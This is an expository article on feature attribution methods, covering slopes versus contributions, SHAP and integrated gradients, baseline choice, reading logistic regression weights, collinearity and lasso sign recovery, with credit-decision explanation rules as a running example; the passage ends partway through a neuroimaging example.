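# Feature Attributions in Linear and Nonlinear Classifiers: Stability, Sign Consistency and Faithfulness

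## Linear and nonlinear classifiers and what an attribution says

A classifier is a function, usually fitted to past cases, that takes a description of a new case and returns a category or the probability of one. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". The measurements in the description are called features, such as an applicant's income or the number of times a word occurs in an email. A feature attribution is a number that shows how much, and in which direction, one feature moved the classifier's output. Developers use attributions to find out what a model relies on, and companies use them to explain automated decisions to the people affected.

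In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must give its principal reasons. The official interpretation of that rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids the lender from leaving out a principal one. The Bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the Bureau withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of the regulation in 2026, but that neither change affected the duty to give accurate reasons.

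Suppose the lender's model predicts default, so a positive attribution counts against the applicant. For one applicant, the correct attributions are +1.5 for late payments, +0.8 for card balances and −0.6 for length of credit history. If the lender's software reports +0.7 for late payments, the first two reasons swap places in the letter, but both still belong there. If it reports +0.6 for credit history, the letter cites a factor that helped the applicant. The applicant will struggle to catch this mistake because the notice need not give a direction. The CFPB's own example allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". An error in size can also do harm, because an understated reason may drop off a short list, but the remaining reasons are still true, whereas an error in sign adds a false reason that the applicant may act on.

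### Weights and slopes

Most classifiers that choose between two classes first compute a raw score, the logit, and then turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88% and a logit of −1 gives 27%. The logit is the log-odds of the positive class, ln(p/(1 − p)). Because the sigmoid is always increasing, a small increase in a feature moves the logit and the probability in the same direction, but not by the same amount. Going from a logit of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, while going from 4 to 5 adds about one. The method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), from the US bank Wells Fargo, uses the logit because the model is usually simpler on that scale.

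In a linear classifier the logit is a weighted sum of the features. Take two features, a and b, and the logit

2a − b.

The weight of a is +2 and the weight of b is −1. Raising a by one unit adds 2 to the logit, whatever the values of a and b. This multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, a factor statisticians call an odds ratio. Logistic regression is a classifier of this kind.

For a classifier that is not linear, the nearest thing to a weight is the local slope: the partial derivative of the output with respect to one feature, taken at one particular input. In the linear case the slope is just the weight. Now take the logit

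a + b − 3ab.

Its slope in a is 1 − 3b, which is +1 when b = 0 and −2 when b = 1. The sign changes at b = 1/3.

A rough example of such a function is a classifier that detects negative film reviews, with a = 1 if the review contains "not" and b = 1 if it contains "bad". Either word alone is a mild sign of a negative review, but together they make "not bad", which suggests a positive one. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this pattern. If each word alone adds 1 to the logit, both together must add 2, but the correct change here is −1.

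| a | b | 2a − b | slope in a | a + b − 3ab | slope in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +2 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |

The effect of a in the nonlinear classifier therefore depends on the value of b. In some nonlinear classifiers, though, the effect always has the same sign. With the logit a + b + ab and features that are never negative, the slope in a is 1 + b, which varies in size but stays positive. A classifier is monotone in a feature if the direction of that feature's effect never reverses, and lenders often impose this property. Nair and colleagues imposed it on six of the ten features in their demonstration, a neural network trained on simulated credit-card customers.

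The other four features could have nonlinear effects, and some of them did. One was the share of an applicant's open cards with more than half the limit in use, which was 0.501 for the comparison profile. Two refused applicants had higher values, but the feature counted slightly against the one at 0.577 (+0.012 on the logit) and slightly in favour of the one at 0.525 (−0.024). With a single fixed weight, both contributions would have had the same sign. They are tiny beside total logit gaps of 3.2 and 5.9, so neither would have appeared as a reason in a refusal letter. The data were also simulated, so the example shows that the sign can flip in an ordinary-looking credit model, but not how often it does.

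### Two questions that share a name

Those credit figures are not slopes. They answer a different question, and the literature uses the word "attribution" for both.

A slope measures how the output changes when a feature rises a little. A contribution is the share of the difference between the output and the baseline output that the method credits to one feature's value. The baseline is the reference for this comparison, and it may be one input (a typical approved applicant, an all-black image) or a set of inputs.

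Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguished slopes from contributions using a model of savings. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro is better put in the second investment. If a saver put 1,000 euros in the first and 10 euros in the second, the contributions relative to a baseline of nothing invested are 1,050 and 100 euros, so over 90% of the capital came from the first. Both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" and contributions "global", and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) keeps those names and argues that each kind of attribution should be compared only with others of the same kind. The names can be confusing, because most other writers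 use "local" for an explanation of one prediction and "global" for a summary of the whole model.

In a linear classifier, a feature's slope is its weight, and its contribution is that weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The slope and the contribution can have different signs. For example, if the logit is 2a − b, the input has a = 1 and the baseline has a = 3, then the slope in a is +2 and the contribution of a is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. The contribution is negative because increasing a raises the score and the input has a lower value of a than the baseline.

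Interactions make the conversion harder, since the term −3ab belongs to neither feature alone. Nair and colleagues split it by averaging over the order in which the features change. Suppose the features change from a baseline of a = 0, b = 0 to a = 1, b = 1. If a changes first, the logit goes from 0 to 1, so a adds 1. If b has already changed, changing a takes the logit from 1 to −1, so a adds −2. The average is −0.5. By symmetry, b also gets −0.5, and the two add up to the full difference of −1. SHAP values, probably the best-known contributions, are based on this average over orders.

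For an input between the corners, the slope and the contribution can have opposite signs. Take a = 1 and b = 0.5, with the same baseline. The slope in a is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The contribution of a is the average of +1 (when a is added first) and −0.5 (when a is added second), which is +0.25. The value of a has, on balance, raised the score, but increasing a slightly would lower it, so the +0.25 is misleading as advice on how to change a.

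Shanklin and colleagues give a lending example in which the choice of attribution method changes the reasons listed in the applicant's letter. A short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Averaging over orders assigns 2 to each half of the pair, so a letter with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If that figure is a clerical error, nothing in the letter prompts the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also mislead, as Shanklin and colleagues note. When a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this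 method assigns zero to both.

European law leans towards explanations of how changes to the input would affect the result. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said it could be appropriate to tell such a customer how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. A slope holds only near the current input, so it may not show how large a change would alter the decision.

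Contributions also depend on the choice of baseline, which can matter as much as the choice of method. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on data in which one feature had a mean of 2 and a true effect of one unit of output per unit of feature. Slope methods gave that feature about 1 for every case. For the same network, contributions averaged about 2 against a baseline of zero. When the baseline was the feature's mean, they centred on zero, and a case with an average value got a contribution near zero. Koenen and Wright argue that much of the reported disagreement between attribution methods comes from such differences in what the methods measure, more than from some being better than others.

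The CFPB's comment gives lenders two choices of baseline, though it doesn't use that term. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the pass mark because they think the letter should show where the application fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues allow for that but used a much stronger profile in their demonstration, one with a 1.6% predicted chance of default. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the contributions add up exactly to the applicant's score gap from the chosen passing applicants, and the paper concludes from this only that they account for that particular comparison. The contributions would also add up exactly if the comparison applicants were badly chosen, so this property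 can't show which baseline to use.

The baseline is often missing from the explanation a reader receives. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes the instructions given to a language model that writes explanations for the people concerned. The instructions describe a SHAP value by its size (how strongly the feature influenced the prediction) and its sign (towards the adverse outcome or the favourable one). This is a fair short description, but it omits the baseline the value is measured against, although the same instructions do supply typical values for the accepted group where these exist.

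### Stability and faithfulness

An attribution is stable if it changes little under changes that should not matter much, such as a small edit to the input, a new random seed, a fresh sample of training data, or a different estimator for the same quantity. It is faithful if it matches what the classifier does when the feature changes. Neither property is evidence of the other, though people tend to assume otherwise.

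An explanation can be stable without being faithful. Suppose the logit is a + b − 3ab and an explanation gives the slope of a as +1 for every input. The explanation never changes, but it has the wrong sign when b = 1, where the true slope is −2. Similarly, a lender that sent every refused applicant the same letter would be giving a stable explanation that could be wrong for some of them.

An attribution can be faithful without being stable. The exact slope of the same logit is 1 − 3b, which is +0.04 at b = 0.32 and −0.05 at b = 0.35. The sign flips over a difference in b that may be smaller than the error in measuring it. This instability is a property of the classifier, so an explanation that smoothed it away would hide how the classifier actually behaves. Still, "close to zero" might be more useful to a reader than either sign.

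### Many features, many of them correlated

A high-dimensional classifier takes hundreds to hundreds of thousands of features. A text classifier may have one for every word in its vocabulary, a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has about 150,000 numbers, and gene-expression data cover some 20,000 genes. Researchers also train small classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activations of larger models, and a probe's features are thousands of unnamed numbers. With so many features, most attributions are small, so their signs change easily.

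Such features also come in correlated groups. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours, genes in one pathway switch on together, and "Los" predicts "Angeles". Correlation damages stability because weight can shift between correlated features with little loss of accuracy. In the extreme case, two features a and b are always equal. Then 2a − b and −a + 2b both equal a, so the two classifiers give the same outputs on the data. The weight of a is +2 in the first and −1 in the second, even though each set of weights is perfectly faithful to its own model. Chance during training may decide which classifier the developer gets.

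Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general version for rankings. If equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. In their example, a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio is retrained 20 times on the same data, and income can rank first about half the time and the ratio the other half. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings. These rankings use only the size of each attribution, so the 68% does not count sign flips.

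Correlated features also make faithfulness hard to check, because changing one feature while holding the rest fixed produces cases that never occur, such as an applicant whose card debt exceeds their total debt. Nair and colleagues warn that a fitted model is unreliable outside the range of its data, so its response to such cases is poor evidence of how it treats real applicants. Their remedy is to change correlated features together and give the group one joint contribution. This loses detail, and the joint contribution need not equal the sum of the separate ones. For one of their refused applicants, the two measures of debt had separate contributions of +0.028 and −0.201, which sum to −0.173, but a joint contribution of −0.328.

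## Reading the weights of a logistic regression

A logistic regression has one weight for each feature, and analysts convert that weight into four numbers: a change in log-odds, an odds ratio, a change in probability and a contribution. A contribution can have the opposite sign to the weight, and overlooking this causes several common mistakes.

### Log-odds and odds ratios

Most directly, a feature's weight, w, is the change in log-odds (the logit) when that feature increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Holding the others fixed matters because real features often vary together, and correlation between them can even give a fitted weight an unexpected sign.

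Few people think in log-odds, so statistical software often also prints the odds ratio, e^w. A weight of 1.61 (about ln 5) gives an odds ratio of 5, so one more unit of the feature multiplies the odds by 5 and two more units multiply them by 25. A weight of −1.61 gives an odds ratio of 0.2, so one more unit divides the odds by 5. An odds ratio of 0.2 is therefore a negative effect as strong as the positive effect of 5, although in a table it can look like a small positive effect.

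People also tend to read an odds ratio of 5 as "five times as likely", which is nearly right only for rare outcomes. With that ratio, a risk of 0.1% becomes 0.5%, but a risk of 25% becomes 62.5%, which is only two and a half times as high.

Odds ratios from different models are hard to compare. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) relays a warning that they also reflect differences between people that the model's features leave out, and that these differences vary between models, samples and groups. For example, suppose the true logit is 1.61a + c, where c is +2 for half the population and −2 for the other half, independently of a. Within each half, the odds ratio for a is 5 and its weight is 1.61. A model without c can fit only the average risks, which are 50% when a = 0 and 69% when a = 1, so its odds ratio is 2.2 and its weight is 0.79. Both weights are positive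 and correct for their own models, but someone comparing them could wrongly conclude that a matters less where c is missing.

### From weights to probabilities

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, use an example with two people to show why a weight is a poor guide to changes in probability. Alice's predicted risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25. The model labels anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Both learn that one feature has a weight of ln 5 and want to know how a one-unit increase in that feature would affect their predictions.

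Alice's odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 0.556, which is a risk of 0.556/1.556, or 0.357. Bob's odds rise from 0.25/0.75, or 0.333, to 1.667, which is a risk of 0.625. The same weight and the same change in the feature add 0.257 to Alice's risk and 0.375 to Bob's, and only Bob becomes high-risk.

Multiplying the slope of the probability in a feature by a small change in that feature approximates the resulting change in probability. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so the slope in a feature with weight w is w·p(1 − p). This is 0.145 for Alice and 0.302 for Bob. The slope is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals w/4, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The approximation is poor for a full unit, because it gives 0.145 for Alice when her risk rises by 0.257. For a tenth of a unit, it gives 0.0145, compared with a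 true change of 0.0154.

The factor p(1 − p) is always positive and multiplies all the weights equally for a given person, so it doesn't change their signs or ranking. Only the size of the effect varies from person to person.

### A test with practitioners

Dervovic and colleagues tested whether people can do this kind of reasoning. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own bank, JPMorgan, and 46 replied. They analyzed responses from the 36 who completed the training examples and answered more than 35% of the scenarios.

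Each scenario showed the weights of two models with two features each, a logistic regression and a linearised version of it that replaces the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Each weight in the linearised version is the original divided by about 5.2, and can be read directly as a change in probability. For example, a weight of ln 5 becomes 0.31, so a one-unit increase in that feature adds 0.31 to the probability for any input, until the output reaches 0 or 1. Respondents were not told what kind of model either was. They saw each model's output for one input and had to predict the direction and approximate size of the change when one feature moved.

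The questionnaire reproduced in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* shows that logistic weights are hard to read because the effect of a feature depends on the model's starting output. In two scenarios, a feature with a logistic weight of 0.301 rises by 3.455. When the output starts at 0.088, it increases by 0.13, and the closest answer offered is "around 0.10". When it starts at 0.686, it increases by 0.17, and the closest answer is "around 0.20". The linearised model's output changes by 0.20 in both scenarios.

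Respondents did slightly better with the linearised model on questions about direction (the 95% confidence interval for the gap in success rates was 3 to 16 percentage points) and better by a wider margin on questions about size (23 to 50 points). When asked about size for the logistic model, respondents most often answered "don't know" and least often answered correctly. When asked which model was easier to use, 13 respondents chose the linearised model, one chose the logistic model, and the rest said neither.

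The study is good evidence that even specialists struggle to work out the size of an effect from a logistic weight. It is weaker evidence about direction, because the two models' weights had the same signs in every scenario, and anyone who read only the signs would have scored equally on both. The respondents were also colleagues of the researchers, and they had to guess that a sigmoid was involved. An analyst who knows the formula and has a calculator would estimate size better.

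One remedy is to linearise the model, which makes it slightly less accurate. Linearising also turns predictions below 7% or above 93% into 0 or 1, so it is unsuitable where the difference between 97% and 99.99% matters. A simpler remedy is to keep the logistic model and tell each person how much their own probability would change if they changed the feature by an amount they could plausibly manage.

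### Units and standardising

A weight depends on the units of its feature. If income is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, its weight is 1,000 times as large, but the model's predictions are identical. The odds ratio also changes, from e^w to e^(1,000w). The contribution, w(x − baseline), stays the same because the weight is multiplied by 1,000 and the difference in income is divided by 1,000.

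| Reading | Formula | Depends on the input? | Depends on the units? | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds | w | no | yes | that of w |
| Odds ratio | e^w | no | yes | above 1 if w is positive, below 1 if negative |
| Slope of the probability | w·p(1 − p) | yes, through all the features | yes | that of w |
| Contribution to the logit | w(x − baseline) | yes, through this feature only | no | can be opposite to w |

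Analysts often standardise features to make their weights comparable. They subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that one unit becomes one standard deviation. This multiplies the weight by the standard deviation, which is positive, so the weight's sign doesn't change.

Standardising can change the ranking of features, however, because a standardised weight combines the strength of a feature's effect with how much the feature varies in the data. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has a weight of 2 for a rare word, found in 1% of reviews, and 0.5 for a common word, found in half of them. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so their standardised weights are 0.20 and 0.25, and the common word now ranks first. That ranking is reasonable for describing what separates reviews across the whole dataset, but in a single review that contains both words,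 the rare one still adds four times as much to the logit.

If training penalises large weights, as it often does, standardising also changes the model itself. Income in thousands of dollars needs a larger weight than income in dollars, so the penalty shrinks its effect more. Standardising before the fit removes this dependence on units.

### Why attribution methods agree on a linear classifier

The logit of a linear classifier is a constant plus the sum of each weight times its feature. When applied to this logit, the main attribution methods also give each feature the contribution w(x − b), where w is the feature's weight, x is its value in the input and b is its value in the baseline.

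Gradient times input difference multiplies the local slope by x − b. The slope is w everywhere, so the result is w(x − b).

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines integrated gradients as x − b multiplied by the average slope along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x. The slope of the logit is w everywhere on that line, so the result is again w(x − b).

In a linear classifier, switching this feature from b to x changes the logit by w(x − b), regardless of the order in which features change. Its SHAP value is the average of this change over all orders, so it is also w(x − b).

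Interventional SHAP uses a background set of rows instead of a single baseline. It calculates the contribution against each row and averages the results, a procedure that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls random baseline Shapley. The average of w(x − b) over the rows is w(x − m), where m is the feature's mean in the background set. For the logit 2a − b from the introduction, if the input has a = 1 and the two background rows have a = 0 and a = 4, the contributions of a are +2 and −6, which average to −2. The mean row, with a = 2, gives the same result, 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives this equivalence as a reason to consider the mean a good baseline for linear models.

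*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, derived the same formula by assuming that features are independent. Interventional SHAP doesn't need that assumption, because it swaps in background values whether or not they fit the rest of the input. The formula fails for conditional SHAP, which takes correlation into account. Suppose the logit is a, and a second feature b always equals a but has a weight of zero. Knowing b reveals a, so b gets all the credit if it comes first in the order and none if it comes second. On average, b gets half the credit, even though it has no effect on the classifier's output.

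Agreement on linear classifiers extends beyond these methods. Ancona and colleagues proved that, with a baseline of zero, three more methods agree: two that pass scores backwards through a network and one that sets features to zero one at a time. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) give a more general reason, which covers any method whose attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, are zero for features the model ignores, and add when models are added. A linear logit is a sum of one-feature models. In each of these, every other feature gets zero, so the one feature used gets the whole difference, w(x − b). Adding the attributions from these models gives the formula for the full logit.

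When several methods give the same answer for a logistic regression, their agreement is not additional evidence for that answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) treats the agreement as a test of the code. It used a logistic probe trained on 32,768 features extracted from the activations of the language model GPT-2 Small, and the methods' results differed by less than a millionth of a logit. A larger difference would have pointed to a bug, or to methods using different baselines or outputs.

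The identity holds for the logit but not for the probability, so the choice of output matters. With Alice's original position as the baseline and her position after the one-unit rise as the input, integrated gradients and SHAP both give the feature the full change in probability, 0.257. Gradient times input difference gives 0.370, which is the slope at the new position multiplied by the one-unit rise.

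Curvature alone can make gradient times input difference disagree with integrated gradients and SHAP. If the output is a², the baseline is 0 and the input is 3, gradient times input difference gives 6 × 3 = 18, while integrated gradients and SHAP both give 9. When integrated gradients and SHAP use the same single baseline, they disagree only if features interact. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) shows that they then match on any model that is a sum of smooth one-feature functions.

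### Averaging contributions can lose the sign

To summarise a whole model, analysts often average each feature's contributions over many inputs. If they keep the signs, the average for a linear classifier is

w × (evaluation mean − background mean),

where the evaluation mean is the feature's average over the inputs being explained. Suppose w = 2, the evaluation mean is 0.08 and the background mean is 0.10. The average contribution is 2 × (0.08 − 0.10) = −0.04. A feature that raises the logit for every input now appears to have a slight negative effect.

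If the evaluation rows and background rows are random samples from the same population, a feature's mean differs between them only by chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged signed SHAP values over 2,000 evaluation rows against a background of 100 rows, which may matter for the results of their probe experiment. With samples of that size, the two means of a yes-or-no feature present in 10% of cases would typically differ by about 0.03, almost entirely because the background set is small. If the feature's weight were 2, its average contribution would typically be about 0.06 above or below zero. Drawing a new background set could reverse the sign even if the classifier and evaluation rows stayed the same. Larger samples don't solve the problem, because they only bring the average closer to zero.

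The signed average is meaningful when the evaluation and background rows differ by design. If the evaluation rows are refused applicants and the background rows are approved ones, a feature's signed average is its contribution to the gap between the two groups' average logits. Its sign then depends on both the feature's weight and which group has the higher average value of that feature.

A general summary can combine the mean absolute contribution, for size, with the sign of the weight. Another option is the average marginal effect, which Dervovic and colleagues mention as an alternative way to linearise a model. It is the mean of w·p(1 − p) over the data. Every term has the sign of w, so the average does too.

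### Features that are usually zero

A mean baseline causes a different problem for features that are zero in most inputs, such as word counts. For example, a feature that equals 1 in 13% of inputs and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.13. If its weight is +2, it contributes 2 × (1 − 0.13) = +1.74 when it is present and 2 × (0 − 0.13) = −0.26 when it is absent. So the feature contributes negatively in 87% of inputs even though its weight is positive.

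These numbers are correct as contributions, because an input without the feature has a lower logit than an average input. The mistake is to take the most common sign as the direction of the feature's effect. Measuring sign consistency across inputs would make this mistake more convincing, since the wrong direction would score 87%. The features in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment are also zero about 87% of the time, and the experiment used the mean as its baseline.

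In text, absent features far outnumber present ones. A 20-word film review leaves out at least 9,980 words of a 10,000-word vocabulary. With a mean baseline, each absent word that occurs somewhere in the background set gets a contribution opposite in sign to its weight. In a classifier that detects positive reviews, "superb" would count slightly against every review that doesn't contain it.

A baseline of zero avoids this. Absent words contribute zero, and each present word contributes w times its count, which always has the sign of w. Xie and Al-Moubayed rejected a zero baseline because it makes the contribution of every inactive feature zero, but that is an advantage for someone who wants to know which words in a review affected its score.

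Zero is a bad baseline when its meaning is arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives an example in which being male lowers a model's output by 10. If the data code men as 1 and women as 0, gender contributes −10 to a man's output against a zero baseline. If the coding is reversed, it contributes 0, although the model's predictions are the same. With a mean baseline and equal numbers of men and women, it contributes −5 under either coding.

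## Checking whether the sign of a logistic weight can be trusted

The sign of a weight in a fitted logistic regression always gives the direction in which the logit changes as that feature increases. People usually infer more from the sign, and those inferences can be wrong. For example, a lender may assume that a model fitted to next year's applicants will have the same sign, and a doctor may assume that a negative weight means patients with the disease tend to have lower values of the feature.

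The random seed is rarely the reason a logistic weight changes sign. Many software packages fit logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. The penalised loss is strictly convex, so a given dataset and penalty have exactly one best set of weights. A solver that converges reaches those weights from any starting point, whereas a neural network's loss has many low points, and retraining can end at a different one. If two seeds give a logistic weight different signs, either a solver stopped too early or the seed changed something else, such as which rows went into the training set. The weights still depend on the data sample and the strength of the penalty.

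### Correlated features

When two features rise and fall together, few cases show what happens if one changes without the other, and only those cases show how to divide the effect between them. In linear regression, if two features have correlation r, the standard error of each weight (its typical sampling error) is larger than it would be without correlation by a factor of

1/√(1 − r²).

Suppose a feature's true weight, meaning the weight that unlimited data would give, is 0.5, and its standard error would be 0.2 if the features were uncorrelated. The fitted weight is then negative only if it lands more than 2.5 standard errors below the true weight, which has a probability of 0.6%. A correlation of 0.95 multiplies the standard error by 1/√0.0975, or 3.2, which raises it to 0.64. Zero is now only 0.78 standard errors below the true weight, and the probability of the wrong sign is about 22%.

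| Correlation | Standard error | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 1.42 | 36% |

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so bringing 0.64 back down to 0.2 takes about ten times as many examples.

The errors in the two weights mostly cancel when the weights are added, because when one estimate is too low, the other is too high by a similar amount. If both true weights are 0.5, their sum is 1.0, and its estimate has a standard error of only 0.20 at a correlation of 0.95. The data show clearly that the logit goes up when both features rise together, but give little evidence of which feature is responsible. An analyst can report the joint effect with confidence but should leave out the separate signs.

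With more than two features, r² becomes the share of a feature's variance that all the other features together can predict. This share can be high even if no single correlation is, so a table of pairwise correlations can miss the problem. If a lender's data include five independent debts of equal variance and their total, the total has a correlation of only 0.45 with each debt, but the five debts together predict it perfectly. Without a penalty, the data therefore do not determine any of the six weights.

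For logistic models the formula is approximate. Each example is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability, so a case at 50% counts about 25 times as much as a case at 99%. The relevant correlation is therefore mostly that among borderline cases, which may be higher or lower than in the whole dataset. The standard errors that software prints for an unpenalised logistic regression already account for this weighting and for collinearity, so multiplying them by the factor would count collinearity twice. The probabilities in the table assume normally distributed errors, which is reasonable only in large samples.

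### Separated classes and surplus features

Sometimes a weighted sum of the features puts every positive training example on one side of a threshold and every negative one on the other, which statisticians call separation. Multiplying all the weights and the intercept by the same number greater than one then moves every predicted probability closer to the correct answer, so an unpenalised fit has no best set of weights. The solver keeps making the weights larger until it hits a limit on steps or precision, and their final sizes depend on that limit. A single feature can cause the same problem. If the word "superb" occurs only in positive reviews, increasing its weight always improves the fit.

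A ridge penalty makes the weights finite again, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, which matters most when features outnumber examples. Suppose a training set has three features and two examples, a positive one with values (1, 0, 1) and a negative one with values (0, 1, 1). The weights (1, −1, 0) give logits of 1 and −1, and so do the weights (3, 1, −2). The second weight is negative in one solution and positive in the other, and the training data favour neither. A ridge penalty makes the fit unique and favours the first solution, whose squared weights add up to 2 instead of 14, so the sign of the second weight comes from the penalty.

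A probe with 30,000 features and 5,000 training examples has the same problem on a larger scale. Its weights can move in at least 25,000 independent directions without changing the weighted sum for any training example.

### Sign recovery with the lasso

When there are many features, analysts often use the lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. Its results look easy to read because they are a short list of features, each with a plus or minus sign. The lasso has sign recovery if the probability that every fitted weight has its true sign tends to 1 as the sample grows. For a weight whose true value is zero, this means the fitted weight must be exactly zero.

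Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, showed that for linear regression this depends almost entirely on one property of the data, the irrepresentable condition. Call a feature relevant if its true weight is not zero. Let C₁₁ hold the correlations among the relevant features, C₂₁ the correlations of the irrelevant features with the relevant ones, and s the signs of the relevant features' true weights (+1 or −1). The condition is that every entry of

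|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ s|

is less than 1. To compute one entry, regress an irrelevant feature on all the relevant ones, multiply each coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's true weight, add up the results and drop the sign of the total.

If every entry stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso recovers the signs, provided the penalty grows at a suitable rate with the sample. If an entry stays at 1 or more and the set of features is fixed, the lasso's chance of failing doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows, even if the analyst picks the ideal penalty after seeing the data. Zhao and Yu also proved that the condition is sufficient when the number of features grows with the sample, but they could not meaningfully establish that it is necessary in that case.

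When two relevant features are independent of each other and an irrelevant third feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each, whether the condition holds depends on the signs of the relevant features' true weights. If both weights are positive, the entry for the third feature is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the condition fails. If one is positive and the other negative, the entry is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the condition holds.

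This happens because the lasso, as its penalty relaxes from a very high value, first gives weight to the feature with the largest covariance with the outcome. With true weights of 1 and 1, that is the irrelevant third feature, whose covariance is 1.2, while each relevant feature's is 1. With true weights of 1 and −1, the third feature's covariance is zero. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 rows and coefficients of 2/3. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant feature first and kept it as the penalty relaxed. When they were −2 and 3, a suitable penalty excluded it.

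More data would not help. Even with unlimited data, a lasso that minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of absolute weights returns 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07 when the true weights are 1, 1 and 0. The two relevant features keep their correct signs, but the irrelevant feature wrongly gets a positive weight.

Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by drawing random correlation matrices, with all the relevant weights positive. It held in every draw with 1 relevant feature out of 8, in 83% of draws with 4 out of 32, in about 20% with 32 out of 256, and in none with 64 out of 256. Random matrices are a harsh test because the correlations in real data often follow a pattern. The condition always holds when features form a sequence and their correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each step between them. It also holds when every correlation is safely below 1/(2q −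 1), where q is the number of relevant features. This limit is 0.11 for five relevant features and 0.026 for twenty. An analyst can check the limit for an assumed q, but checking the condition itself requires knowing which features are relevant and the signs of their weights, which the analyst is using the lasso to find.

Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, proved a counterpart for logistic regression. They studied Ising models, which are networks of variables that each equal −1 or +1, such as politicians' votes on a bill. The probability of one politician's vote, given all the others, follows a logistic regression. A positive weight means that two politicians tend to vote together, given the other votes, and recovering the signs of all the weights is enough to recover the network.

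Their condition has the same form but replaces correlations with the Fisher information matrix, which counts each example in proportion to p(1 − p). It also adds up absolute values, so it has to hold whatever the signs of the true weights. If the third feature's entries in that matrix were also 0.6 and 0.6, the total would be 1.2 and the condition would fail even for weights of opposite sign. The lasso might still succeed, since the theorem shows only that the condition is sufficient.

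When the condition holds and the relevant features don't depend too strongly on each other, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d³ log p, where p is the number of variables and d is the largest number of relevant features for any one of them. Going from 1,000 variables to 1,000,000 doubles the number of examples needed, and going from 5 relevant features to 10 multiplies it by eight. The smallest weight whose sign the method is sure to recover is proportional to √(d log p/n), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, and it assumes Ising variables, which word counts and neural activations are not. It explains why sparse logistic models can work with more features than examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the signs in a particular model are correct.

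### Features that cancel noise

Even the true weight can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first measures a brain signal plus heartbeat interference (x1 = signal + noise), and the second measures only the interference (x2 = noise). Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1).

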